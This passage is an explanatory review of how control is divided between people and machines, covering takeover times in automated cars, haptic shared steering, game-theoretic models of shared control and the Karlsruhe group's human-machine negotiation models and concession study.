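Most of the evidence on how well people take over control comes from cars that drive themselves under set conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. The driver may be watching a video when the request comes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Putting a hand on the wheel doesn't count, since drivers do that almost by reflex.

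In one collection of 520 takeover cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds. Most drivers are fairly quick, but a minority take much longer, so a system designed around the average driver will leave some people with too little time.

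Many researchers give drivers 7 seconds to take over control of the car, although some find that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the traffic. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, and in one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15. Drivers with little time take over faster, but they drive worse and tend to overreact. With more time, they respond later, control the car more steadily and have fewer accidents. Beyond some point, extra time stops helping and can do harm, because a driver who can't yet see a reason for the request may treat it as a false alarm.

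Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long its current driver will need to take over, and to add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. With that buffer, a driver expected to need 3 seconds would get 9, so at 120 km/h the car would have to detect a situation it can't handle from 300 metres away.

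Cars don't always hand over control early enough for the driver to react. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in September 2025, tested two real cars in situations beyond their limits. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. An average driver would still have been reacting when the car crossed the line.

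Takeover time is also hard to predict, because many factors affect it. Liang and colleagues count 23. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, from November 2025, notes that side tasks generally slow drivers down, but that two drivers doing the same task may need different amounts of time. Safe takeovers also depend on more than speed. In *Highly automated driving*, a study from December 2025, working memory predicted whether drivers avoided a collision better than hand-eye coordination or driving experience did.

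*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (January 2026) cites earlier studies which found that take-over requests work better when they combine sound and visuals than when they use either alone. Those studies also found that drivers take over faster if the request indicates what to do.

Researchers have no agreed measure of a good takeover. Some use the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre and treat a longer time as better. A driver can score well on this by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and may annoy or endanger the driver behind. Many experiments also use simulators, where takeover times can differ substantially from those on the road.

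These results complicate the idea of passing authority to whoever is better placed. A driver may be much better than the car at handling roadworks but worse for the first three seconds after taking over. A switching rule should therefore compare the machine with how well the person will perform just after the handover.

### Software agents that wait, act or hand back control

A software agent faces a similar choice when it doesn't know whether to carry on alone. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, give the example of an assistant that manages someone's calendar and email. It can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but it shouldn't cancel an important meeting. They argue that builders of such agents can draw on decades of research into transfer of control, the study of when an agent should act, ask, wait or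 hand a decision back.

In that research, asking is a process that takes time. The user may not answer, and the delay itself does harm. Suppose the user's choice of meeting time is worth 10, the assistant's own choice is worth 6, and each hour of waiting reduces the value by 1. If there is a 50% chance of a reply within the next hour, waiting gains 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 on average, which is more than the 1 lost, so the assistant should wait. If the user is on a flight and the chance is 10%, waiting gains only 0.4, and the assistant should choose. It should also choose if other people are about to take the slot and another hour would reduce the value by 5, even if the user usually answers quickly.

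The best plan may therefore be for the assistant to ask, wait for a while, and then decide by itself. It may also be able to give the user more time, for example by postponing the meeting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked out strategies of this kind in 2002 for software assistants in an office.

Some coding agents already use a simple switching rule. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after a certain number of blocked actions in a row. A fuller rule would also depend on whether the agent can undo the action, what permission it has, how uncertain the result is and whether the user is available. Mirsky and colleagues add that users should be able to limit an agent's tools and tasks without specifying every action, and that the agent should respect those limits even if a calculation favours more autonomy.

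Handing a decision back to a person helps only if they are able to make it. A user who returns to a half-finished task after an hour may lack the context, time or expertise to take over, much like a driver who is watching a video when the car hands back control. The agent can help by recording what it has done, which actions are still running and what it has promised other people, and by including that record with its request.

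## Both act on the controls at the same time

In shared control, the driver and the machine both steer all the time, and if they disagree, the driver feels it in the wheel. The driver never lets go, so there is no handover, whereas a driver who has been watching a video while the car drove itself needs several seconds to take back the wheel and drives worse at first.

### Two torques on one wheel

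In haptic shared control (haptic means "relating to touch"), a motor and the driver both apply torque to the steering wheel at the same time. The wheel follows the sum of the two torques, and the car follows the wheel as usual. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe the common version as a virtual spring. The software continually calculates the best steering angle, and the motor pulls the wheel towards it, more strongly the further the driver holds the wheel from that angle.

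The stiffness of this spring determines how hard it is to overrule the machine. Suppose the software aims for a wheel angle of 0° and the driver wants 10°. At a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree, the driver has to apply 1 newton-metre to hold the wheel there. At 0.5, it takes 5 newton-metres. With no stiffness, the driver steers alone, and if the spring is too stiff for the driver to overcome, the car steers itself. If designers keep the motor weaker than the driver, the driver can still overrule the machine but has to push against the motor to do it.

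A driver's arms also act like a spring, which is stiffer when the muscles are tense. Let *k*ₕ be the driver's stiffness around a preferred angle θₕ, and *k*ₘ the machine's around θₘ. Ignoring friction and the wheel's own tendency to centre itself, the wheel settles at

θ = (*k*ₕθₕ + *k*ₘθₘ) / (*k*ₕ + *k*ₘ)

This is a weighted average, with λ = *k*ₕ / (*k*ₕ + *k*ₘ) as the human's weight. If the driver is three times as stiff as the machine, the wheel in the example settles at 7.5°. If the machine then triples its stiffness, the wheel moves to 5°, and the driver can bring it back to 7.5° by tripling their stiffness too. Drivers can therefore change their share of control by tensing or relaxing, which they do partly by reflex.

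The machine can vary its stiffness as well. Abbink and Mulder's group in Delft built a lane-keeping system that stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of the lane and a gas pedal that stiffened as the car ahead got closer.

### Blending by formula

Some cars have no fixed mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so a computer can combine the driver's command with its own and send the result to the road wheels. The driver might turn the wheel by 10° and get the effect of 6° without feeling why. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, argue that each partner should directly perceive how the other is changing the result, without waiting for the vehicle to respond. In the 2011 paper, Abbink and colleagues add that mixing inputs makes the vehicle seem to handle differently over time. The driver may then lose a feel for how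 it responds and find it hard to tell when to disagree.

A designer who blends commands also has to choose the weights. Wang and colleagues describe a rule by Jiang and Astolfi that gives the human full control in safe conditions, the machine full control in dangerous ones, and a preset mixture in between. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) bases the weights on agreement, measured by multiplying the two steering commands and adding up the products over a short period. The total is positive if both have been steering the same way, and the machine then gets more weight to relieve the driver. If they have been steering in opposite directions, the total is negative and the human gets most of the control.

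These two rules resolve disagreements in nearly opposite ways. If a driver swerves towards a car in the next lane and the machine steers away from it, the machine prevails under the first rule and the driver prevails under the second. The second rule works better if the driver is avoiding something the sensors have missed. Banik and Hovakimyan object that blending rules often lack theoretical guarantees.

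### The horse and the rider

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, compares a good automated vehicle to a horse. A cyclist hurrying through a crowded park has to stop to read a map, but someone on horseback can read it on the move, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the rider can feel what it is doing through the seat and reins. On a loose rein the horse chooses the path, and on a tight rein the rider directs it closely. A horse that is unsure where to go may slow down and try to get the rider involved again. The report proposes giving vehicles an active joystick that works in a similar way, which the driver would grip firmly to take the lead.

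Abbink and colleagues report that Goodrich and colleagues later put two such modes into a flight simulator. In loose rein, the stick is stiff around the machine's preferred position, so the pilot mostly feels what the machine is doing. In tight rein, the machine's stiffness drops and the pilot does most of the steering. The pilot can change from loose to tight by keeping up a firm push. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2018) had eight people test a continuous version, in which the operator's grip force adjusted the strength of the guidance. They suggest that this adjustment could also serve as an override if the guidance malfunctions.

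The case for haptic shared control is that people stay in command, take part all the time, and know what the automation is doing, as Billings wanted for pilots. A supervising driver can overlook a dashboard light, but is less likely to miss a wheel that pulls the wrong way. Abbink and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which steering support improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. They acknowledge that most such studies compared shared control with manual driving rather than with automation, and that hardly anyone had studied the long-term effects of shared control.

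A survey of car owners gives some support to the idea that sharing control keeps people involved. For *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), IIHS, a US road safety institute, surveyed 1,260 regular users of driver assistance. The Ford and Nissan systems kept working when the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped steering. The owners watched videos of their type of car passing a pickup with a trailer that was touching the lane line. Those whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely if the trailer had been weaving. These are stated intentions, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways. In its safety ratings, IIHS asks for systems that share the steering and don't switch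 off whenever the driver adjusts the wheel.

### Fighting the wheel

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, wrote up a debate they had held in front of students for a decade. Abbink argues that drivers and cars should share control for as long as drivers have to answer for the automation's failures. Once manufacturers can take responsibility, he would let control switch between driver and car. De Winter prefers switching now, and points out that horse riding is difficult and has a high rate of injury. Flemisch and colleagues had themselves warned that riding takes a lot of training.

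De Winter also thinks the benefits are too small. In a 2017 simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 cm from the middle of the lane without support and 7.4 cm with it. They also drove faster with support, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel out the safety gain. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the support above a certain speed. But automation can keep to the middle of a lane more precisely than people can, so if precision is the aim, de Winter sees no reason to involve the driver. Abbink answers that the driver is there to catch the automation's errors. The strength of his case therefore depends mostly on what happens when the automation fails. Petermeijer, the third debater, adds that a driver may have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else.

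Another problem is that people sometimes fight the forces. When Griffiths and Gillespie placed obstacles in the middle of the lane, drivers with lane-keeping support worked harder and hit more of them than drivers without it, because the wheel kept pulling them back. The system could switch off when the driver signals a lane change, but drivers sometimes forget to signal. In 2010, Tsoi and colleagues had the software change its target lane if the driver pushed hard enough and the traffic allowed it. This felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and signalling made the hill less steep. De Winter replies that software can never predict drivers' intentions perfectly, so some conflicts will remain.

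In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured steering conflicts between 24 drivers and the automation in a simulator. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation turned the wheel against each other. The software followed a recorded path and never adapted to any driver, so a car can seem to understand its driver just because it rarely resists. Conflict was about as common when control switched between driver and automation as when they shared it.

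Shared control can also have after-effects. Suppose a bend takes 2 newton-metres of torque and the motor is supplying 1.2 of them. If the motor cuts out, the driver is still applying only 0.8, and the car starts to run wide. If the driver has been pushing against the motor, the wheel jumps in the driver's direction when the resistance disappears. De Winter adds that drivers who get used to support could gradually become worse at steering without it, because research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance doesn't help people learn and may even hinder them. Nobody has shown whether this would be better or worse than the loss of skill from switching.

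One way to limit dependence is to withdraw help gradually. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) does this to teach racing skills. At the highest level of assistance, the motor cancels the learner's torque and the software has full control. The learner steers alone at the end of training.

### Three meanings of "leader"

Some researchers model shared steering as a game, because the best push for each partner depends on how the other pushes. In a simple version, the human pushes with *h* and the machine with *m*, and the output is *h* + *m*. The human wants an output of 1 and the machine wants 0. Each pays the square of its distance from its target plus the square of its own effort:

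human's cost = (*h* + *m* − 1)² + *h*²

machine's cost = (*h* + *m*)² + *m*²

The human's best response to the machine's push *m* is *h* = (1 − *m*)/2, and the machine's best response to the human's push *h* is *m* = −*h*/2. If they choose simultaneously, both conditions hold at *h* = 2/3 and *m* = −1/3. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own push.

| Arrangement | Human's push | Machine's push | Output | Human's cost | Machine's cost | Total cost |
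|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (Nash) | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Human commits first | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Machine commits first | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Machine doesn't push | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lowest total cost (cooperative) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In a Stackelberg game, the "leader" is the partner who commits first, knowing how the other will respond. A human leader foresees that the machine will cancel half of any push and therefore pushes less. The output drops to 0.2, further from what the human wants, but the human saves enough effort to be better off overall. The follower responds afterwards and can still change the result, whereas in a leader-follower design the leader's choice stands.

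Some experiments call whichever partner is more active the leader, as in *Follow the force* (Liu, Leib and Franklin, 2023). Eleven people each tilted one side of a virtual board to roll a ball to a target, while a program controlled the other side. Feeling the program's force improved coordination only when the person was the less active partner, and it didn't significantly change how long the task took.

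The cooperative solution minimises the total cost. Both push by 0.2 in the same direction, so the machine helps the human move away from the machine's own target. The machine's cost is 0.20, compared with 0.08 when it follows a human who commits first, so following would be better for a machine designed to minimise only its own cost. The human also has a reason to deviate, because if the machine is sure to push by 0.2, the human can reduce their own cost from 0.40 to 0.32 by pushing 0.4. A designer can program the machine to cooperate but can't ensure that the human will.

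All these solutions assume that the partners know each other's targets and how heavily each weighs effort, but a real car has to estimate these. Suppose the machine wrongly estimates the human's target as 2 and pushes with −0.67, as the Nash solution then requires. The human's best response is to push with 0.83, which gives an output of 0.17 and a total cost of 1.86, much higher than if the machine had done nothing. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by estimating the human's behaviour during the task, without assuming that the human is perfectly rational.

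A low total cost also doesn't make the output right. If the machine's target is 0 because it has detected a cyclist, the cooperative output of 0.4 could cause a crash.

### Left or right of an obstacle

The game also fails if the human's target is to the right of a tree, at +1, and the machine's is to the left, at −1. When both choose at once, the human pushes with 1 and the machine with −1, and the car goes straight into the tree. The cooperative solution also sends it into the tree, but with no effort from either. Under the formula, the midpoint counts as a fair compromise because it is equally far from both targets. A designer could add a large cost for hitting the tree, but the partners would still have to choose the same side.

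In 2010, Della Penna and colleagues proposed leaving that choice to the driver. When an obstacle appears, the motor reduces the wheel's stiffness around the angle that leads into it, so that the driver can easily steer away in either direction. If the danger is very urgent, the stiffness can become negative, which means the wheel pushes away from that angle and the driver would have to tense up to keep heading for the obstacle. Once the driver picks a side, the software changes its target and helps with the turn. Abbink and colleagues report that, in a simulator, drivers with this support crashed less often, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than drivers without it.

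Here the driver leads in choosing a side, and driver and machine share control while steering around the obstacle. This works less well when the machine has a good reason to choose one side, such as a motorcycle in the driver's blind spot, because the driver can't tell the reason from a push on the wheel. *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, 2016) likewise limits shared control to operating the controls. It proposes a fast negotiation between driver and car when their intended manoeuvres differ.

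## Equal partners negotiate until one gives way

The Karlsruhe group moved disputes over manoeuvres away from the steering wheel. In its designs, the driver and the car each pick from a short list of manoeuvres, the driver can see what the car has picked, and for a few seconds either may give way. *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first version and tried it in simulation. Rothfuß later developed two models of how long each partner should hold out, and built them into machines for experiments with a simulated robot and a driving simulator.

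### The case for equal authority

If two partners had the same goal, reasoned equally well and could tell each other everything, they would agree without negotiating. Rothfuß gives the example of a navigation system that shows the travel time of every route to a driver who has nothing to add. In most disputes, though, neither partner can share all its information. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) point to radar and radio links between cars, which cover traffic far beyond what a driver can see, and to infrared sensors for firefighters in powered suits. Displaying all these data could overload the person. The person can't tell the machine everything either. A driver who noticed a removal van about to pull out would reach the junction before they could finish describing it.

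When one partner leads, the follower's information affects the decision only if the leader uses it. Switching authority doesn't solve this, because a car that hands the decision back to an attentive driver may then have to follow that driver into a traffic jam that only the car has detected.

Negotiation lets a partner's reasons affect the outcome even if the partner never explains them. If a car has received reports of a standstill beyond the left turn, turning left would mean a long delay, so the car holds out for longer than it would if the road were only slightly slower. A driver who meets unusually long resistance can infer that the car has an important reason for it. How long each partner holds out can therefore show how much is at stake, provided that both hold out longer when they have more to lose.

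Rothfuß also hopes that drivers who help choose manoeuvres will stay aware of the traffic and supervise the car better. Drivers can still switch the automation off to get their way on a turn, but they then lose its help with the driving.

### A schedule for giving way

In the first of the two models, the adaptive negotiation model, each partner gives every option a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. Both begin by offering their best option. If these differ, either partner can offer further options at any time. Neither can withdraw an offer, so the partners can only move closer to agreement. They agree as soon as one offers something the other has already offered.

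Each partner also has a target utility, the lowest value it will currently settle for, which falls to zero by a deadline *T*. If the best option has a utility of 1, the target at time *t* is

1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*e*)

where *e* is the concession rate. At *e* = 1 the target falls in a straight line. Below 1 it stays high and drops late, and above 1 it drops early. A partner offers an option of utility *u* when the target has fallen to *u*, which happens at

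*t* = *T*(1 − *u*)^*e*

Rothfuß recommends allowing three seconds per option, roughly the time drivers need to take in a situation and react. Suppose a driver and a car have 9 seconds to choose between left, right and straight on. The driver prefers left, the car prefers right, and straight on is poor for both. The driver gives right a utility of 0.3 and has a concession rate of 1, so the driver would give way after 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 seconds. The car gives left a utility of 0.6 and has a rate of 0.5, so it gives way first, after 9 × √0.4 = 5.7 seconds, and they turn left.

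Now suppose the car receives a report, which the driver doesn't see, of a queue beyond the left turn. This lowers the car's utility for left to 0.4, so it would hold out until 7.0 seconds. The driver gives way first, at 6.3 seconds, and they turn right instead.

The second result also shows a weakness, since the side with more to lose gave way. The driver gave up 0.7 by turning right, while the car would have given up only 0.6 by turning left. The car won because its lower concession rate makes it hold out longer for the same stake.

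### Learning how the other partner concedes

The machine can estimate the person's concession rate by a form of Bayesian learning. It starts with a list of possible combinations of concession rate and preferences, all equally likely. Whenever the person makes an offer, or lets time pass without making one, the machine reduces the probability of the combinations that would have led to something else. It keeps each of them slightly above zero in case the person's behaviour changes.

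The machine has to observe several disputes with different stakes to tell a stubborn driver from one with a lot to lose. A driver with a utility of 0.3 for the other option and a concession rate of 1 would give way at 6.3 seconds, but so would a driver with a utility of 0.51 and a rate of 0.5. The first driver loses 0.7 by giving way, and the second loses only 0.49.

Once the machine has an estimate, it predicts how the dispute would end under each concession rate it could adopt and picks the rate that best balances a good result against a quick one. Suppose every second of negotiation multiplies the value of the result by 0.93. In the original example, where the car's utility for left is 0.6, the car predicts that the driver will give way at 6.3 seconds. Holding out until then is worth 0.93^6.3, or about 0.63, while giving way at once is worth 0.6. The car should therefore hold out, and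 the model selects the most yielding rate that still wins, just under 0.39.

This makes the machine better at negotiating but not necessarily a better partner, because the calculation counts only the machine's own utility and the time taken. As a result, the car in this example wins a dispute in which the driver had more to lose, 0.7 against 0.4.

The machine changes its rate gradually, and makes smaller changes when its estimate is uncertain. Rothfuß suggests making these changes between disputes, because if both partners adapted quickly, each would be learning about behaviour the other had already dropped.

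### When the partners are sure to agree

A partner who follows the schedule will have offered every option with a positive utility before the deadline, so the partners can fail to agree only if both still have a worthless option left and offer it at the last instant. Rothfuß proves that they will always agree in time if they never make later offers at the same moment. This requires at least one of them to give even its worst option a utility above zero.

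A designer can meet that requirement by building it into the machine. If the machine's worst option has a utility of 0.05 and its concession rate is 0.2, it will have offered every option on the list after 8.9 of the 9 seconds. The human doesn't have to follow the model, because a person who makes one offer and then waits is certain to get it.

So agreement is guaranteed because the machine always gives way in the end. Rothfuß acknowledges that this gives the human the higher authority, and adds that it suits current legal requirements. A machine that copied the person's behaviour, conceding only when the person did, would avoid this bias, but the negotiation could then go on forever if neither conceded.

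### A war of attrition

Rothfuß's second model adapts the war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974 to describe contests between animals. Disagreement penalizes both partners, and *c*(*t*) is the total penalty to each by time *t*. A partner who accepts the other's option loses *d*. Each partner knows their own *d* but not the other's, and both know how such losses are distributed. The density *f*(*x*) describes how common a loss of size *x* is, and *F*(*x*) is the share of losses smaller than *x*.

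At every moment, a partner compares the cost of waiting slightly longer with the chance that the other will give way in that time, multiplied by *d*. Waiting is worthwhile while the second is larger. If both partners reason like this, each gives way when

*c*(*t*) = ∫₀^*d* *x* *f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x*

The fraction *f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)) measures how likely a loss is to be about *x*, given that it is at least *x*. As time passes, each partner can rule out that the other faces only a small loss, because a partner facing a small loss would already have given way.

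Suppose the losses follow a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail to the right, with a scale of 0.5. The fraction is then 4*x*, and the integral is 4*d*³/3. If disagreement carries a penalty of 0.05 per second for each partner, a partner with 0.4 to lose gives way after 1.7 seconds, and one with 0.7 to lose after 9.1 seconds. Because *d* is cubed, a moderate difference in stakes makes a large difference in how long partners hold out.

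Rothfuß proves that, with two options, neither partner can expect to do better by departing from this rule while the other follows it. With more options, the contest runs in stages, each lasting until someone makes a new offer. The partner who just gave way has learned that the other had more to lose, and updates its beliefs before deciding how long to hold out next. Each partner treats the current stage as the last to keep the calculation manageable. This is also more realistic, since experiments suggest people rarely think more than two or three moves ahead.

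In the model, the partner with more to lose always wins, but the contest can use up the benefit of choosing that partner. If the partners have 0.4 and 0.7 at stake, the second wins after 1.7 seconds, and each has lost about 0.085 by then. The pair is left with 0.7 − 0.17 = 0.53. A coin toss at the start would have avoided those losses and left the pair with 0.55 on average.

The outcome gets worse over many such disputes. If both stakes come independently from the same Rayleigh distribution, the larger one averages 0.81, compared with 0.63 for a partner picked by coin toss. But the partners' combined costs average 0.44, which leaves 0.37. How much this matters depends on whether the costs are real. A robot that stands still while negotiating loses time. A car that is still approaching the junction loses very little, and the cost in the model mainly represents growing pressure to decide.

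The war of attrition also doesn't guarantee agreement. Two partners who each have 0.7 at stake would both still be holding out after 9 seconds. A designer can make the penalty for holding out rise steeply just before the deadline, which pushes both towards giving way, or decide in advance whose choice applies if neither has given way by then.

### The concession study

In early summer 2020, Rothfuß tested whether people concede in the way these models describe. Pandemic rules prevented the planned laboratory negotiations between pairs of people, so 27 volunteers each played against a program at home. In every round they saw four buttons worth different numbers of points, from 1 to 7. The program had its own hidden values for the same buttons. Both could add choices but not withdraw them, and a player earned points only if the two agreed within 12 seconds. In most rounds the program conceded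 at a steady pace, and in some it stuck to one or two options.

Three people didn't try to get the most points, which left 24. To measure how well the models fitted, Rothfuß used the 62 rounds, from 16 people, in which a player had made at least three offers. For each round, Rothfuß adjusted the model to the player's timings and recorded its largest error. That error averaged 0.42 seconds for both models, about as much as ordinary variation in reaction time, but in the worst rounds it reached 7.3 seconds for the negotiation model and 4.8 for the war of attrition.

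Rothfuß concludes that both models are suitable for describing human concessions, but the evidence for the war of attrition is weak. Its cost curve had two adjustable numbers, and each round supplied only two or three timings to match, since the opening offer didn't count. A curve that flexible will usually pass close to so few points whether or not people think that way. The negotiation model fit the timings as well with one adjustable number, which is more impressive.

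A harder test is whether one cost curve can cover more than one round, and here the war of attrition did much worse.

| What a single cost curve had to cover | Average largest error |
|---|---|
| One round with at least three offers | 0.42 s |
| One person in one type of round | 0.67 s |
| One person in all five types of round | 3.6 s |
| Everyone in all five types of round | 4.4 s |

An error of about 4 seconds in a 12-second round makes the model nearly useless for predicting when a new person will give way. A machine would have to learn each person's habits, and perhaps relearn them for each kind of dispute.

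The study also bears on the central argument for negotiating, which is that people hold out longer when they have more at stake. At the average concession rate of 0.2, the negotiation model predicts a second offer after 8.4 seconds if the player's second-best option is worth 6 points, 9.6 seconds if it is worth 5, and 11.1 seconds if it is worth 3. But Rothfuß saw no clear effect of the point values on when people made their offers. At least five people always waited until the last second to make their second offer, whatever it was worth.

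Each person played only three rounds of each type, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The points also had no value outside the game, and a driver late for a train might behave differently. But so far the group has better evidence that it can fit its formulas to people's timings than that those timings reveal what people stand to lose.

### Agreeing on a path

Choosing a turn is a single decision with a natural deadline, but two partners walking down a corridor have to keep agreeing, with no set moment by which they must decide. *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories* (Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann, 2022) extends the negotiation model to this case. The robot in the paper is meant to accompany hospital patients to examination rooms while they lean on its arm. The patient may want to cut a corner while the robot keeps to the right of the corridor.

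The partners negotiate over short movements, each a combination of speed and turning rate for about the next second. The robot estimates the patient's preference from the force on the armrest, so the patient doesn't have to state it. A negotiation begins once the force exceeds a threshold. The robot then checks whether the force has recently grown or shrunk and whether the robot itself has moved towards the patient. If the force shrinks although the robot hasn't moved closer, the patient must be yielding.

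Schneider and colleagues' robot yields more when the patient yields less. This reverses the ordinary tit-for-tat strategy, which would answer stubbornness with stubbornness. They ran three simulations in which a program similar to the robot's own played the patient.

| Simulated patient | Patient's average distance from own path | Robot's average distance from own path |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0.10 m | 0.35 m |
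| Yields somewhat | 0.24 m | 0.28 m |
| Yields a lot | 0.58 m | 0.08 m |

A patient who never yields ends up leading, and one who yields readily ends up following the robot. This may be what a hospital wants, and Schneider and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds of the patient's right to self-determination. But the outcome depends on how stubborn the patient is rather than on whether they have a good reason. The method also relies on both partners heading for the same place, so that a path between their preferences is acceptable. It doesn't deal with a patient who wants to turn left when the robot is turning right.

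Schneider, Varga and Hohmann (2025), in *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning*, asked what an equal partnership needs to work. They drew each partner as a column of points, one for each level of the task, with arrows for the signals between points. Equal cooperation on a level requires a closed loop, in which signals can travel from one partner's point on that level to the other's and back. When the human leads, the machine receives the human's intentions but sends nothing back that could change them. None of the six earlier designs they drew this way had a closed loop for planning a path, though the Karlsruhe group's own tablet for choosing turns had one for decisions.

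Partners can also negotiate without a screen, through the forces they apply to a shared object. In a simulation, a person and a robot arm moved a 100 kg object together. The person aimed for a position of 5 metres and the robot for 10. When they exchanged no information about their targets, they ended up holding the object between the two positions and pushing against each other with about 11 newtons each. When they told each other their targets directly, they settled at 7.5 metres and stopped pushing against each other. When both had to infer the other's target from the forces, they settled at 7.32 metres because their early estimates were wrong.

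The simulated person and robot agreed because Schneider and colleagues had programmed each to move its target steadily towards the other's. They note that real people may behave differently and that researchers would first have to study how people reach agreement. A closed loop is necessary but not enough to make the partners equal. A car that displays an objection, waits for the driver's answer and then always obeys has a closed loop, but the driver still leads.

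### Stubborn drivers and mismatched scales

People who negotiate with the same machine every day will learn when it gives way. The car in the example holds out until 7.0 seconds because of the queue on the left. A driver who barely cares, with a utility of 0.8 for turning right, would concede after 1.8 seconds if they acted on their true preference. By waiting just over 7 seconds instead, the driver can turn left every time, gaining 0.2 while the car loses 0.6.

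A machine that adapts can make this worse. In the earlier calculation, the car held out against a driver who would give way at 6.3 seconds, because winning was worth 0.63 and conceding 0.6. If the driver has a record of waiting until 8.9 seconds, winning is worth only 0.52, so the car gives way immediately. From then on, the driver's past stubbornness lets them win without waiting.

Rothfuß suggests that the machine could respond to stubborn people either by conceding early, which saves time, or by becoming equally stubborn. Another option is to penalize insisting. In part of the 2020 study, players could click two or three times to mark a choice as important, but they lost one or two points if they got that choice. A signal that carries a penalty is harder to abuse than one that only takes patience. But a quarter of the players never used it, and a real car has no obvious equivalent of points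 to deduct from the driver.

Even honest partners may measure their preferences on different scales. Rothfuß illustrates utilities with routes, scoring each by the time it saves over the slowest route, as a fraction of the most that any route saves. Routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do routes of 10, 30 and 50 minutes. In either case, a car with a concession rate of 0.5 would accept the middle route only after 6.4 of the 9 seconds, even though that route takes 1 minute longer than the fastest in the first case and 20 minutes longer in the second.

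A fixed scale solves this particular problem. Suppose the car scores every route by how much shorter it is than an hour. In the first case, the middle route is worth 98% as much as the best one, and the car gives way after 1.3 seconds. In the second, it is worth 60% as much, and the car gives way after 5.7 seconds. Rothfuß recommends choosing utilities that can be compared between situations when the possible range is known.

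A driver's dislike of a busy road and five minutes of the car's estimated travel time have no common scale, so in practice the designer decides which outweighs the other by choosing the machine's concession rate. In the first example, lowering the car's rate from 0.5 to 0.2 makes it hold out until 7.5 seconds instead of 5.7, so the car wins instead of the driver. Although both partners still have the same formal right to act, the manufacturer has decided who will usually prevail.

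### Time pressure and the fallback rule

Negotiation may take too long in a moving vehicle. In 9 seconds, a car covers 125 metres at 50 km/h and 300 metres at 120 km/h. Rothfuß considers the method unsuitable for highly time-critical situations, which rules out emergencies where designers let machines brake or steer by themselves. The method suits choices a driver can anticipate, such as a turn or a motorway exit.

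Even with enough time, small delays can change the result. When the car was set to hold out until 7.0 seconds, the driver lost by giving way at 6.3. If the driver had glanced at a mirror and made the same offer a second later, the car would have given way first. The machine can't tell a determined driver from one who is looking elsewhere. Players in the 2020 study often needed up to two seconds to make their opening choice. A clear signal that a negotiation has begun would help, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

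Finally, the designer needs a fallback rule for when the partners haven't agreed by the deadline. Rothfuß would give the final decision to the human where the consequences are serious, and might give it to the machine where only comfort is at stake. Either way, one partner becomes the leader when time runs out. A driver who wants to turn left, and knows the car will do so if they can't agree, has no reason to concede. The negotiation then works like a leader-follower design with a delay, unless the driver treats the machine's resistance as a useful warning.

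A fallback that both partners dislike would give both a reason to settle. In the 2020 study, players who failed to reach agreement got no points. At a junction, the fallback could be to drive straight on, if that were bad for both. But there won't always be a safe option that both partners dislike equally, and if straight on suits one of them slightly better, that partner can wait for the other to give way.

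## Do equal partners decide better than a leader and a follower?

The Karlsruhe group has tested its negotiating machines with people twice, once in a driving simulator and once with a simulated rescue robot. Both times, people performed better with negotiation than with the other designs, and mostly preferred it. But the driving task suited equal partners unusually well, and the robot's software was set up to give way to any operator who insisted.

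### Four trips across a grid

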